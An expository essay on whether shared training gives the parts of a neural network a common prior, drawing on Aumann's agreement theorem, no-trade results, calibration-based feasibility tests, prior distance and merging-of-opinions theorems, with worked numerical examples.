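# Whether Shared Training Gives the Parts of a Neural Network a Common Prior

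## Common priors and the parts of a neural network

A prior is the set of probabilities an agent assigns before taking a given piece of evidence into account. Agents have a common prior when each agent's beliefs can be derived by updating the same probability distribution on what that agent has observed. Most of game theory and information economics assumes a common prior, and two well-known theorems rely on all or part of this assumption. In his agreement theorem, Robert Aumann proved that people with a common prior cannot "agree to disagree". In their no-trade theorem, Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved that private information alone gives rational traders no reason to bet.

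A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which training fits to data. Researchers often treat parts or versions of such a system as if each had its own beliefs. Examples include the separately trained members of an ensemble, the experts that divide the work within a large model, the circuits that carry out particular computations, and the personas in which a language model writes. "Component" here means any part or version treated this way. The components of one system come from the same data and the same measure of error, so one might expect them to have a common prior if anything does. If they do, a disagreement between two components means that one has information the other lacks, and pooling their information should end it. If their priors differ, they may still disagree however much information they exchange.

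### Conditioning, and the definition of a common prior

Suppose the world is in one of four states, a, b, c or d, each with probability 1/4, and an event E holds only in a and d. The prior probability of E is then 1/2. Someone who learns that the state is not d conditions on this evidence by dropping d and rescaling the other probabilities to sum to one. Each becomes 1/3, and since E holds in only one of the remaining states, a, their posterior probability for E is 1/3. In general, the posterior for E after evidence I is p(E | I) = p(E ∩ I) / p(I), the share of I's probability that also lies in E.

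The four states come from Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, where two people face them. Person 1 learns whether the state lies in {a, b} or in {c, d}. Person 2 learns only whether or not it is d. The full definition generalizes this set-up. It needs a state space Ω, which lists every way the world might be, and for each agent i an information partition Πᵢ, which cuts Ω into cells. In state ω, agent i learns that the state is somewhere in the cell Πᵢ(ω) and learns nothing more. A distribution p on Ω is a common prior if, for every agent i, every state ω and every event E, the agent's probability for E in that state equals

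p(E ∩ Πᵢ(ω)) / p(Πᵢ(ω)),

where every cell has positive probability. In the more general framework that Frahm (2018), in *A Note on Bayesian Rationality and Correlated Equilibrium*, sets out, each agent i has a prior pᵢ. The common prior assumption is the further claim that all the pᵢ are the same.

The definition requires only that the agents' posteriors could all have come from p. No agent needs to have held p or be able to write it down. This makes the definition easier to apply to neural networks, because an image classifier outputs probabilities only after it receives an image, and never outputs a distribution over the images it might receive.

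### Where the agreement theorem uses the common prior

An event is common knowledge between two people when both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal, however much their evidence differs.

Two people with a common prior can know each other's probabilities for an event E and still disagree. Suppose the true state is a. Person 1 knows only that the state is a or b and gives E a probability of 1/2. Person 2 knows only that it is a, b or c and gives E a probability of 1/3. Each can work out the other's probability. But person 2 cannot rule out c, and in c person 1 could not rule out d, where person 2 would be certain of E. So person 2 does not know that person 1 knows her probability, and the disagreement can persist. It ends if they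 announce their probabilities in turn. When person 2 announces 1/3, both can rule out d. If the state were c, person 1 would then lower his probability to 0. He repeats 1/2 instead, so person 2 learns that the state is a or b and moves to 1/2 as well.

To prove this, let P be the smallest event that is common knowledge in the true state. P is a union of cells of person 1's partition, and because his posterior for E is common knowledge, it has the same value q₁ in each of those cells. So p(E ∩ C) = q₁p(C) in every such cell C, and adding up over the cells gives p(E ∩ P) = q₁p(P). The same sum over person 2's cells gives p(E ∩ P) = q₂p(P), hence q₁ = q₂. This last step uses the common prior, because both equations contain the same p. With separate priors p₁ and p₂, the sums show only that q₁ = p₁(E | P) and q₂ = p₂(E | P), which need not be equal.

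Aumann's proof needs more than a common prior. Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* lists assumptions that Aumann's wording leaves out, including that the agents commonly know which distribution is their common prior and commonly know that each of them updates it by conditioning. Separately trained networks lack this knowledge of one another unless someone supplies it, so a difference between their outputs would not by itself refute a common prior. The amount of communication needed is a poor explanation for continued disagreement. Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* proves that two agents with a common prior can, with high probability, bring their expectations of a quantity between 0 and 1 to within ε of each other by exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits, regardless of how much each of them knows.

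Agreement also does not guarantee truth. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1997), a survey of the literature that followed Aumann, gives an example in which two scientists initially assign a probability of 75% to a false proposition. They run different experiments, then exchange estimates until they agree on 78%.

### The no-trade theorem needs less

The agreement theorem extends from probabilities to expected values, and so to bets. Bonanno and Nehring explain that two risk-neutral people with a common prior cannot have common knowledge that both expect to gain from a bet in which one pays the other. An agreeable bet, from which every party expects to gain whatever their private signals, is therefore evidence against a common prior.

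Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved a result of this kind for markets. They divide the state into θ, which affects what the traders' goods are worth to them, and x, which does not but may carry information about θ. The traders are at least weakly risk-averse and have already traded until, judged by their priors, no further exchange contingent on θ could benefit one of them without hurting another. Each then receives a private signal. Suppose it is now common knowledge that some new trade contingent on θ is feasible and that everybody likes it at least as well as not trading. Then everybody is indifferent between that trade and not trading, and strictly risk-averse traders do not trade.

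Suppose two agents share a prior on which θ is equally likely to be 1 or 2, and each gets partial information about a signal x that runs from 1 to 5. When x = 3, agent 1 knows only that x is 3 or 4 and puts 2/3 on θ = 1, while agent 2 knows only that x is 2 or 3 and puts 2/3 on θ = 2. A one-dollar bet at even odds, with agent 1 backing θ = 1 and agent 2 backing θ = 2, looks good to both. But agent 2 can tell when x = 1 and would refuse the bet then. So if agent 1 knew only that x was 1 or 2, agent 2's acceptance would mean that x = 2, where he has a one in four chance of winning, and he would refuse. By the same reasoning, agent 2 would refuse if she knew only that x was 4 or 5. Both therefore accept only when x = 3, where their chances are even and neither gains on average.

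In this example both agents have the same prior. The theorem requires only "concordant" beliefs, meaning that all traders assign the same probability to each x given each θ. Roughly, they agree on how to interpret evidence. The proof uses this when it averages out x to turn the proposed trade into one that depends on θ alone. Unless everyone averages with the same probabilities, the result may not be a feasible trade. Opinions about θ itself may differ, because the traders have already made any gains available from those differences in the earlier round of trading. Ensemble members and circuits have not had such a round, and for agents who have not traded beforehand, agreeing on how to interpret evidence is not enough to rule out bets. For example, if one forecaster gives θ = 1 a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.4, they can bet at even odds before any signal arrives, and both will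 expect to profit.

### The dispute over the assumption

The classic defence is John Harsanyi's, which Aumann reports: differences in probability should come only from differences in information, since people who have always received exactly the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities. Davis and Dixon-Luinenburg, in *Common Priors*, put a similar thought more briefly. It would be strange if rational beliefs could depend on arbitrary starting features of the agent. Aaronson presses the point with a regress. If two people have different priors, something caused the difference, a teacher perhaps, or a career. Go back to before that influence and the priors were the same, so what looked like different priors were posteriors after different experiences. The regress may end in the genes, and then one can ask why anyone should trust an opinion that different genes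 would have reversed. (The economist Robin Hanson has made a formal argument from the origins of priors.)

Economists usually defend the common prior assumption by arguing that enough common experience will eliminate disagreement, according to Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006), who examine this claim in a model of Bayesian learning in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*. This defense concedes that priors may differ at the start and relies on data to bring the posteriors together. It is also the defense closest to the case of shared training.

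Leonard Savage's theory, from which most economists take their idea of probability, counts against the common prior assumption. Savage started from one person's preferences among acts and showed that, if they meet certain consistency requirements, the person behaves as if maximizing expected utility under some probability distribution. The requirements do not link that person's utilities or probabilities to anyone else's. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists then accepted personal utilities but balked at personal probabilities. Aumann conceded that his theorem might be evidence against Harsanyi, because people who respect each other's opinions do disagree heartily. He did not think this evidence was conclusive, since such people may suspect each other of systematic bias in working out their posteriors.

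A more radical objection is that the common prior may be meaningless. Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, considers two readings of game theorists' models. In the first, the states are a notation for what the players now believe about the world and about each other's beliefs, so a stage before anyone had information is meaningless. In the second, the players really did once hold probabilities over everything, including their own future actions, a picture Gul calls distinctively non-Bayesian. Dekel and Gul add, in *Rationality and Knowledge in Game Theory*, that the reasons for treating a model as common knowledge do not justify assuming that players have a prior over its states. Bonanno and Nehring partly answer the objection. They show that two agents have a weak form of common prior exactly when there is no feature of their beliefs, within a broad class, on which it is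 common belief that they differ. This gives the assumption a meaning that does not depend on an earlier stage.

Neural networks present Harsanyi's position in a sharper form because they can literally meet his condition of identical information. No two people have received exactly the same information, but two ensemble members can have processed exactly the same examples. If they still give different probabilities, the cause may be only an arbitrary random number at the start of training. A defender of Harsanyi would then have to say that at least one of the networks is not fully rational, which may well be true but does not make their priors common. Different priors would not be a disaster for the theory, either. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* argues that giving up the common prior assumption does not mean that anything can happen, contrary to what people sometimes claim.

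### What the training loss acts on

A network's weights are its adjustable numbers. Training usually starts from random weights and runs the network on examples. The loss measures how badly the output fits an example. For a network that outputs probabilities, the loss is normally minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the right answer, which is about 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5. Gradient descent computes whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A training run repeats this step many thousands of times. The seed is the number that fixes the run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples.

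The average of this loss is lowest when the output for each input matches how often each answer occurs with that input. If 70% of the emails with certain features are spam, the best output for them is 0.7, whatever the random seed. An output that the loss scores directly therefore has a fixed target, at least where examples are plentiful. This makes a common prior look plausible, but the loss scores only some components directly.

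| Component | What it is | What the training loss acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble member | One of several separately trained networks whose outputs a user combines | That member's own output |
| Expert | A subnetwork in a mixture-of-experts layer, where a router chooses which experts process an input | The routed and weighted output of the chosen experts |
| Circuit | A subset of a network's units and connections that carries out an identifiable computation | The summed output of all circuits |
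| Persona | A recurring character, with its own apparent beliefs and traits, that a language model can express | The text produced in the persona's context |

Suppose that two circuits each add to a logit, the score that a network converts into a probability, and that the total for "spam" is 3, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.95. The circuits might contribute 2 and 1. Converted separately, those would be probabilities of 0.88 and 0.73, which both mildly favor "spam". Or they might contribute 5 and −2, which would be 0.99 and 0.12, probabilities that strongly conflict. The loss is the same in both cases, so on this example gradient descent does not favor one split over the other. Experts whose outputs a layer adds together can similarly produce the same total in different ways.

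Training a language model with one loss on one body of data can teach it personas that express conflicting opinions, because the model learns to predict text written by people who disagreed with one another. On a flat-earther's blog, for example, the model gets a lower loss by predicting flat-earth sentences.

Because a network is trained, a claim about its prior must also specify whether that prior comes before the training data or before the current input. The prior before training belongs to the untrained network and depends on its architecture and starting weights. The prior before the current input belongs to the trained network and already includes what the network learned from the data. Two components might have different priors before training and nearly the same prior after it.

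### What counts as a belief

Researchers who attribute a belief to a component may mean an output probability (such as 0.7 for spam), a probe reading, or a disposition to act, such as a tendency to take one of two bets. A probe is a small classifier fitted to a network's activations, the numbers its units pass on while processing an input, to read off, for example, whether the network represents a sentence as true. The disposition sense is the closest to Savage's theory, in which, as Frahm explains, a rational agent acts as if it maximized expected utility and need not calculate anything.

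A model's output probabilities, probes on its activations, and its actions can imply different beliefs. A language model writing as a flat-earther might give a high output probability to the sentence "the earth is flat" while a probe on its activations classifies the sentence as false. Still in character, the model might plan a flight along a great circle, as if the earth were round. The persona's prior would then depend on which measure is used. For an ensemble member, the output probability is the natural choice. Experts and circuits usually produce only intermediate numbers, so any belief assigned to them is partly an interpretation, and two probes fitted in different ways could yield different beliefs for the same circuit.

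Components with different priors can give the same outputs where the training data are dense and different outputs elsewhere, so matching outputs do not establish a common prior. Components with a common prior can also give different outputs, because each may have a private signal. It remains an open question whether shared data and a shared loss produce a common prior or only similar outputs.

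## Testing whether forecasts could come from a common prior

A common prior rules out agreeable bets, which are bets from which every agent expects to gain. When the number of states is finite, such a bet always exists if the agents have no common prior. One can therefore test for a common prior by looking only at the agents' posteriors.

### The converse of the no-trade theorem

Morris (2020) recounts in *No Trade and Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* that he proved the converse in his 1991 thesis, a year after Nau and McCardle had shown it implicitly in a paper on games. Yossi Feinberg found it independently in 1996, and Dov Samet then gave a geometric proof because, as Morris recalls, Samet found the earlier proofs mysterious.

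Samet's *Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets* (1998) shows that a finite model has a common prior exactly when it has no agreeable bet. A bet here is any set of payoffs to the agents that depend on the state and sum to zero in every state.

Suppose two agents with no private signals give an event probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, and a ticket pays $1 if the event happens. If the first agent buys the ticket from the second for $0.55, each expects to gain $0.15. Both expect to gain at any price strictly between $0.40 and $0.70. An outsider can also profit from this gap by buying a ticket from the second agent for $0.475 and selling one to the first for $0.625. The outsider keeps $0.15 whatever happens, and each agent still expects to gain $0.075. *Belief consistency and trade consistency* (Lehrer and Samet, 2014) shows in general that an outsider can exploit such a gap.

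Samet's proof treats each probability distribution as a point. With two states, the possible distributions form a line segment; with three, they form a triangle, and so on. An agent has one posterior for each cell of their information partition. Any prior that yields these posteriors is a weighted average of them, where the weights are the prior probabilities of the cells. Any weights are allowed, so the agent's possible priors form the convex hull of the posteriors, which is the set of all their weighted averages. A common prior is a point in all the agents' hulls.

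If two such hulls do not meet, a flat surface separates them. Its equation assigns a number to each state, and with a suitable constant added, these numbers have a positive expectation under every distribution in one hull and a negative one under every distribution in the other, so they are the payoffs of an agreeable bet. In the ticket example, each agent has only one posterior, so the hulls are the single points 0.7 and 0.4, and the price of 0.55 separates them. Samet extends the separation argument to any number of agents.

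There is a catch, which is that Samet's common prior may give some cells zero probability. Imagine two classifiers that agree about every picture of a cat and contradict each other about every picture of a dog, where both can tell cats from dogs. A distribution containing only cats would count as their common prior. To exclude such cases one can require the prior to give every cell positive probability. Hellman and Pintér (2026), in *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior*, explain that Morris's version of the theorem matches this stronger requirement. It rules out "acceptable" bets, in which nobody ever expects to lose and somebody in some state expects to gain. A bet that pays nothing on cats and trades tickets on dogs is acceptable, so the two classifiers fail. (With infinitely many states the link between common priors and agreeable bets can break, but a digital network run on a fixed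 set of inputs needs only the finite theorem.)

### When two networks see the same input

Suppose two ensemble members have trained on the same examples and receive the same image. If they are Bayesians with the same prior, and their only evidence is the training data and the image, they must give the same forecast, even if they know nothing about each other. If one network outputs 0.7 and the other 0.4, this model of them is false.

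But the model combines several claims, and we can keep the common prior by dropping the claim that both networks have the same evidence. Both receive every pixel, but one may respond mainly to an animal's outline and the other mainly to the texture of its coat, in which case each would have a private signal. This reading has a precedent in statistics. *Coherent combination of experts' opinions* (Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera, 1995) defines an expert as someone who shares your world-view but knows more than you do, so that you would adopt her opinion if she revealed it. Experts in this sense can differ only because they have different information.

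A drawback of this redescription is that each network now corresponds to a Bayesian who saw less than the network did, since a Bayesian who received the whole image would condition on all of it. Finding out whether the networks really respond to different features requires examining their internals, but checking whether their forecasts are compatible with one prior and different signals requires only the forecasts. This second question has a simple answer when the networks are calibrated.

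### Why calibrated forecasters always have a common prior

Let D be a distribution of cases, each consisting of an input and a label Y that is 1 (positive) or 0 (negative). Let Fᵢ be the probability of a positive label that member i outputs. The member is calibrated on D if, for every value q that it outputs,

P_D(Y = 1 | Fᵢ = q) = q.

We can treat the member's forecast as its private signal, so that two cases belong to the same cell if the member outputs the same number for both. The left side of the equation is then the posterior of someone who starts from D and learns this signal, and the right side is the member's forecast. Since the two are equal, conditioning D on the signal gives the member's forecast. If every member is calibrated on D, this holds for all of them, so D is a common prior. The members output probabilities only for the label, so we are free to use D to fill in whatever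 else they might believe, such as how likely the other members are to disagree.

This argument does not depend on how different members' forecasts are correlated. *Feasible Conditional Belief Distributions* (Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy, 2023) proves the general result that, when the cases with each label are considered separately, a common prior restricts each agent's own forecasts but not the correlation between agents. Anyone who has the labels can therefore test whether D is a common prior by checking the calibration of one member at a time.

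Suppose half of 200 cases are positive. Two members each receive a signal that points to the correct label 80% of the time, and the signals are independent given the label. A member outputs 0.8 if its signal points to "positive" and 0.2 if it points to "negative". Among the 100 positive cases, both signals are right in 64, only the first in 16, only the second in 16, and neither in 4. The counts are the same for the 100 negative cases.

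| Member 1 | Member 2 | Positive cases | Negative cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 64 | 4 | 68 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 4 | 64 | 68 |

Member 1 outputs 0.8 in 100 cases, of which 80 are positive, and 0.2 in the other 100, of which 20 are positive. Member 2 has the same counts, so both are calibrated. In 64 of the 200 cases, one member outputs 0.8 and the other 0.2. Yet dividing every count in the table by 200 gives a single prior that generates all of these forecasts.

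Someone who saw both outputs could forecast more accurately than either member. When the outputs conflict, the right forecast is 0.5, because half of those cases are positive. When both are 0.8, the right forecast is 64/68, or about 0.94. A simple average would still be 0.8, which is too low because the two signals are separate pieces of evidence for the same answer.

Now suppose that whenever one member outputs 0.8, the other outputs 0.2. Member 1 then outputs 0.8 in exactly the cases where member 2 outputs 0.2. A common prior would have to make both 80% and 20% of these cases positive, which is impossible. There is also an agreeable bet, in which the member at 0.8 always buys a ticket from the member at 0.2 for 0.50. Under its own forecast, each member has an expected gain of 0.30 every time.

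With a common prior, the members can conflict in up to 80 of the 200 cases. Among the cases where member 1 outputs 0.8 and member 2 outputs 0.2, at most 20 can be positive, because member 2 outputs 0.2 for only 20 positive cases. At most 20 can be negative, because member 1 outputs 0.8 for only 20 negative cases. That allows at most 40 conflicts of this kind, and at most another 40 with the roles reversed.

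*Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2020) gives the general limit for this kind of example. If each member outputs r half of the time and 1 − r the other half, with r above 1/2, a common prior is possible exactly when they give the same output in at least a fraction 2r − 1 of the cases. With r = 2/3, that minimum is one third, so the members could disagree in two thirds of cases and still have a common prior. Frequent disagreement is therefore weak evidence against a common prior when forecasts are close to one half. As r approaches 1, the highest rate of disagreement compatible with a common prior falls to zero.

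### A test that needs no labels

Often there are many inputs but no labels. One can still record how often each combination of forecasts occurs and check whether any assignment of labels would make all the members calibrated at once. If so, Arieli and colleagues call the joint distribution of forecasts feasible. Samet's theorem applies to models that also specify what each agent believes about the other agents' information. Networks do not usually provide those beliefs, so feasibility is the more practical test.

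For two members the condition is a family of inequalities. Let A₁ be any set of possible forecasts by member 1, and A₂ any set of possible forecasts by member 2. Let m₁ be the average over all cases of member 1's forecast, counting it as zero when it falls outside A₁, and define m₂ in the same way. The distribution is feasible if and only if, for every choice of A₁ and A₂,

P(F₁ in A₁, F₂ not in A₂) ≥ m₁ − m₂ ≥ −P(F₂ in A₂, F₁ not in A₁).

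A common prior implies this because m₁ is then the probability that the label is positive and F₁ is in A₁, and m₂ is the matching probability for member 2. m₁ can exceed m₂ only through positive cases in which F₁ is in A₁ and F₂ is not in A₂, and the probability of those cases is at most the left side. It is harder to prove that the inequalities are also sufficient, a result Arieli and colleagues credit to Dawid and his co-authors.

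To apply the inequality to the example, let A₁ contain only 0.8 and A₂ only 0.2. The first member outputs 0.8 half of the time and the second outputs 0.2 half of the time, so m₁ − m₂ = 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. The left side is the fraction of cases in which both members output 0.8. With independent signals, this fraction is 68/200, or 0.34, so the inequality holds. If the members always give opposite outputs, the fraction is 0 and the inequality fails.

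Arieli and colleagues read the condition as a quantitative version of Aumann's theorem. If the events "F₁ is in A₁" and "F₂ is in A₂" always occur together, both outer terms are zero, and the members' average forecasts on that shared event must be equal. If the events nearly always occur together, the averages must be nearly equal. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) proves a similar approximate result for random variables that are close to being common knowledge.

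Checking every pair is not enough for an ensemble of three or more. Suppose three members' forecasts are spread uniformly between 0 and 1 and vary independently from case to case. Every pair of members passes. Now suppose a mediator trades tickets that pay $1 if the forecast event happens, selling one to each member whose forecast is above 2/3 and buying one from each member whose forecast is below 1/3, at prices the members consider fair. If the members had a common prior, none of them would gain or lose on average, so neither would the mediator. But the mediator takes in an average of 6/9 of a dollar per case, after paying for the tickets bought, and pays out at most 5/9 on average when the tickets are settled. The mediator therefore makes a profit, so the three forecasts have no common prior.

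Arieli and colleagues prove that forecasts from any number of members are feasible exactly when no scheme of this general kind guarantees the mediator an expected profit. They also show that identically distributed forecasts which vary at all cannot be independent once there are enough forecasters, so the outputs of a large ensemble with a common prior must be correlated. Their results cover labels with two values. Morris uses the no-trade theorem to derive the no-profit condition for any finite number of labels, so it also applies to a classifier with many classes.

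Forecasts can pass this test without being accurate. Suppose an overconfident network outputs 0.99 in half of all cases and 0.01 in the rest, but is right only 80% of the time. Two identical copies of it would never disagree, so they would have no reason to bet against each other, and one prior could explain both copies' forecasts. That prior would still be wrong about the world, and an outsider who knew the true frequencies could win money from either copy. Detecting the error requires comparing the forecasts with labels.

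### An outside description

An ensemble can pass the test even if no probability distribution resembling D exists inside the networks. In the derivation, D is the distribution of the test cases, and an observer who knows it uses it to describe the members' outputs. Hellman and Pintér explain that a common prior can show that agents' current beliefs are consistent even if the earlier stage that Gul questioned never happened. In the same way, D shows that the forecasts of calibrated networks are consistent.

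The test also does not recover the priors that agents actually started with, if they had any. Morris observes that his condition places no restriction on what agents believe about their own signals. In the example, member 1's prior might give a 90% chance that member 1 outputs 0.8, while member 2's prior gives a 50% chance. Their posteriors could still pass the test, because it uses only the beliefs each agent holds after seeing its own signal.

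A more serious difficulty for the question of shared training is that calibration is easy to achieve. A weather service and a retired farmer who are both calibrated about tomorrow's rain have a common prior in this sense, though they learned from entirely different experience. A forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day shares that prior too. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* uses that forecaster to show that calibration alone does not make forecasts good. Finding that two networks pass is therefore weak evidence that their shared training did anything beyond making each of them calibrated separately. The result also holds only on D. If both networks receive a kind of input that D does not contain, D gives no posterior for it, and the derivation does not rule out incompatible forecasts.

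Private signals make the test even easier to pass, because an observer who may attribute any signal to each member can almost never rule out a common prior. The calibration argument limits this freedom somewhat by fixing each member's signal in advance as that member's own output. An account in which the signals are features such as outlines and coat textures would be more informative, but someone would have to show that the networks use those features.

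### How far apart two priors are

A trained network is never perfectly calibrated, so its forecasts will usually fail an exact test by some small amount. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* gives a theoretical reason to expect this. It shows that, for two agents, models with a common prior are "nowhere dense" among all models, unless the agents' cells total one more than the number of states. Roughly, this means that otherwise almost any small change to the agents' posteriors destroys the common prior. Measuring how far the forecasts are from having a common prior is therefore more useful than testing only whether they have one.

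That paper builds its measure from a "balanced pair" of priors, p₁ for the first agent and p₂ for the second. In a balanced pair, p₂ gives each of the second agent's cells the same probability as p₁ does, and spreads it within the cell according to the second agent's posterior. Likewise, p₁ gives each of the first agent's cells the same probability as p₂ does, and spreads it within the cell according to the first agent's posterior. If the two priors are equal, they are a common prior. Otherwise, ε is the difference between the expected values that p₁ and p₂ give to some quantity. If both agents' expectations of that quantity are common knowledge, they differ by exactly ε. For the agents at 0.7 and 0.4, ε is 0.3 for the value of the ticket.

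Since ε depends on the quantity, two agents can have different priors and still be unable to disagree about some things. Suppose two networks' priors differ only in how they divide the probability of "dog" among the breeds. Then ε is zero for the question of whether an animal is a dog, and Aumann's conclusion holds for that question as if the networks had a common prior.

Hellman (2013), in *Almost common priors*, introduces a single number, the prior distance, for the model as a whole. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, writes it for two agents as the smallest possible value of

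‖p₁ − p‖₁ + ‖p₂ − p‖₁,

where p₁ and p₂ range over the agents' possible priors, p ranges over all distributions, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences across states. It is zero exactly when a common prior exists. For 0.7 and 0.4 it is 0.6, because the probabilities of the event and of its opposite each differ by 0.3. Hellman proves that at distance δ, it cannot be common knowledge that every agent expects to gain δ times the largest payoff in a bet. At a distance of 0.01, then, if no payoff exceeds a dollar, the agents cannot have common knowledge that each expects to gain a cent.

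Hellman also proves that the distance can shrink but never grow as agents get more information. In Samet's geometry, this is because when a cell splits, its old posterior is an average of the new ones. The agent's hull therefore keeps every point it had and may gain more, so the hulls can get closer together or overlap but never move apart. This makes the worry about private signals precise. The finer the signals an observer attributes to the components of a network, the closer those components will seem to having a common prior.

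Nayebi uses the prior distance in a model of people and AI agents who exchange messages until their expectations are close. They reach this point with high probability even without a common prior. For one task, two agents agree within ε with probability 1 − δ after on the order of S + 1/(ε²δ²) messages, where S is the number of possible states of the task. In Aaronson's result, which assumes a common prior, the number of messages does not depend on S. A task described by 30 yes-or-no features has about a billion states, so in this framework agents with different priors can need a very large number of messages to agree.

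### Agreement through calibration

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) obtains fast agreement without assuming any prior. Each day, a human, such as a doctor, and a predictive model face a new case, and each sees features that the other may lack. They take turns announcing forecasts until these are within ε of each other, and then both learn the true outcome. In place of a common prior, the protocol requires "conversation calibration", which means that the outcome must average v across all the days on which, in a given round, one party forecasts v just after the other forecast w.

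If the new forecast is correct on average given both itself and the previous forecast, replacing the previous forecast with the new one lowers the mean squared error by exactly the mean squared difference between them. As long as the parties' forecasts differ by more than ε on more than a fraction δ of days, each round therefore lowers the mean squared error by more than ε²δ. This error lies between 0 and 1, so this can continue for at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds. Up to constant factors, this is Aaronson's bound for Bayesians with a common prior.

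In the example with 200 cases, member 1 announces its forecast, and member 2 replies with a forecast that takes it into account. The reply is 0.5 if their signals conflict and about 0.94 or 0.06 if they match. The mean squared error falls from 0.16 for either member alone to about 0.12. Member 1 can then adopt the reply, which ends the conversation.

Bayesians with a correct prior satisfy conversation calibration automatically, so the condition relaxes the classical assumptions. It can also be met approximately in practice, since Collina and colleagues give an efficient procedure for converting any predictive model into one that does so, whoever the other party is. The procedure requires learning the outcomes as the days go by. The members of an ordinary ensemble produce their forecasts separately, without such a conversation, and calibrating each member on its own does not determine how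 much weight it should give another member's forecast.

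## What shared data does to different priors

If economists are right that enough common experience eliminates disagreement, it may hardly matter whether a neural network's components had a common prior before training. This is the strongest argument that shared training is enough, and a theorem supports it.

### How opinions merge

Suppose two people watch the same coin being tossed and are unsure how often it lands heads. One has a Beta(1,1) prior, which treats every possible frequency of heads as equally likely. The other has a Beta(20,5) prior and strongly expects heads. Someone with a Beta(a, b) prior initially gives heads a probability of a/(a + b), and after seeing k heads in n tosses gives it (a + k)/(a + b + n). The numbers a and b therefore work like heads and tails the person has already counted.

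| Evidence | Beta(1,1) | Beta(20,5) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tosses | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.300 |
| 6 heads in 10 tosses | 0.583 | 0.743 | 0.160 |
| 600 heads in 1,000 tosses | 0.600 | 0.605 | 0.005 |

The 25 imaginary tosses in the Beta(20,5) prior outweigh 10 real ones, but 1,000 real ones swamp them.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result in 1962, which QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, sets out with a proof. Let P and Q be two agents' probability distributions over endless sequences of observations. Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P if Q gives probability zero to every event to which P gives probability zero. When this holds in both directions, the agents agree on which events are possible, as Miller and Sanchirico (1996) put it in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*. After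 n shared observations, let dₙ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two agents give to any event in the whole future of the sequence:

dₙ = sup_A |P(A | x₁, …, xₙ) − Q(A | x₁, …, xₙ)|.

If Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, then dₙ goes to zero with Q-probability one. If P is also absolutely continuous with respect to Q, both agents are certain in advance that their opinions will merge.

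The proof uses the ratio Q(x₁, …, xₙ)/P(x₁, …, xₙ), which compares the probabilities the two agents gave to the data so far. Under absolute continuity, this ratio converges with Q-probability one to a finite limit above zero. The ratio changes whenever the agents give a new observation different probabilities, so once it has nearly stopped changing, their forecasts must be nearly the same. Without absolute continuity, merging can fail completely. If one agent is certain that a coin lands heads 50% of the time and the other is certain that it does so 60% of the time, neither will ever change their forecast, however many tosses they watch.

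As QuantEcon points out, the theorem guarantees merging only on sequences that the agents themselves expect, and a Beta prior gives probability zero to any exact frequency, such as 0.65. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem covers a coin with that true frequency, and it implies that both posteriors approach the same normal distribution. Merging about the whole future can also be slow. In QuantEcon's simulation of such a coin, the agents start from Beta(1,8) and Beta(8,1). After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss are only about 0.01 apart, but dₙ is still 0.23, so they differ by 23 percentage points on some question about the long run.

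### When the data cannot separate two rules

Merging concerns predictions of further data from the same source. Suppose every training image shows either a red square, which has the label "positive", or a blue circle, which has the label "negative". Two rules fit: classify by shape, and classify by color. Bayes' rule gives

posterior odds = prior odds × P(data | shape rule) / P(data | color rule).

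Both rules give every training label a probability of one, so the likelihood ratio stays at 1 however many images the agents see. An agent who starts with odds of 9:1 in favor of shape keeps those odds, and so does an agent who starts at 1:9. When they first see a blue square, the first agent gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.1.

These agents have seen all the same images and labels, so they have no private signals, and their different forecasts for the blue square cannot come from a common prior. But their forecasts for red squares and blue circles are identical and perfectly calibrated, so a test on the training distribution would not reveal that their priors differ.

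This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins. If the source never produces a blue square, the agents agree about everything it will produce, and if it does, both become certain of the same rule as soon as they see the label. They also come to agree quickly when some labels are wrong. If 10% are wrong, each separating image whose label fits the shape rule multiplies the odds for that rule by 9. After one such image, the agents' probabilities for the shape rule are 0.99 and 0.5. After two, the first is above 0.99 and the second is 0.9.

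How closely the agents come to agree thus depends on the number of images that separate the rules, and even an enormous data set can contain none. If one image in a thousand separates the rules, a random sample of a thousand has a 37% chance of including none.

The opposed odds are an assumption. Networks with the same architecture might all lean toward color, and then the absence of blue squares from the data would not reduce their agreement. Only experiments on trained networks can show how much ensemble members disagree on out-of-distribution inputs. But if they do agree there, the agreement comes from what they had in common before training, because the data did not determine how to classify those inputs.

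### Agreement about signals but not about their meaning

In the shape and color example, the data leave the two rules exactly tied. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) show that disagreement need not become small even when the data come close to identifying the truth. Their article, *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, is the published version of their 2006 paper.

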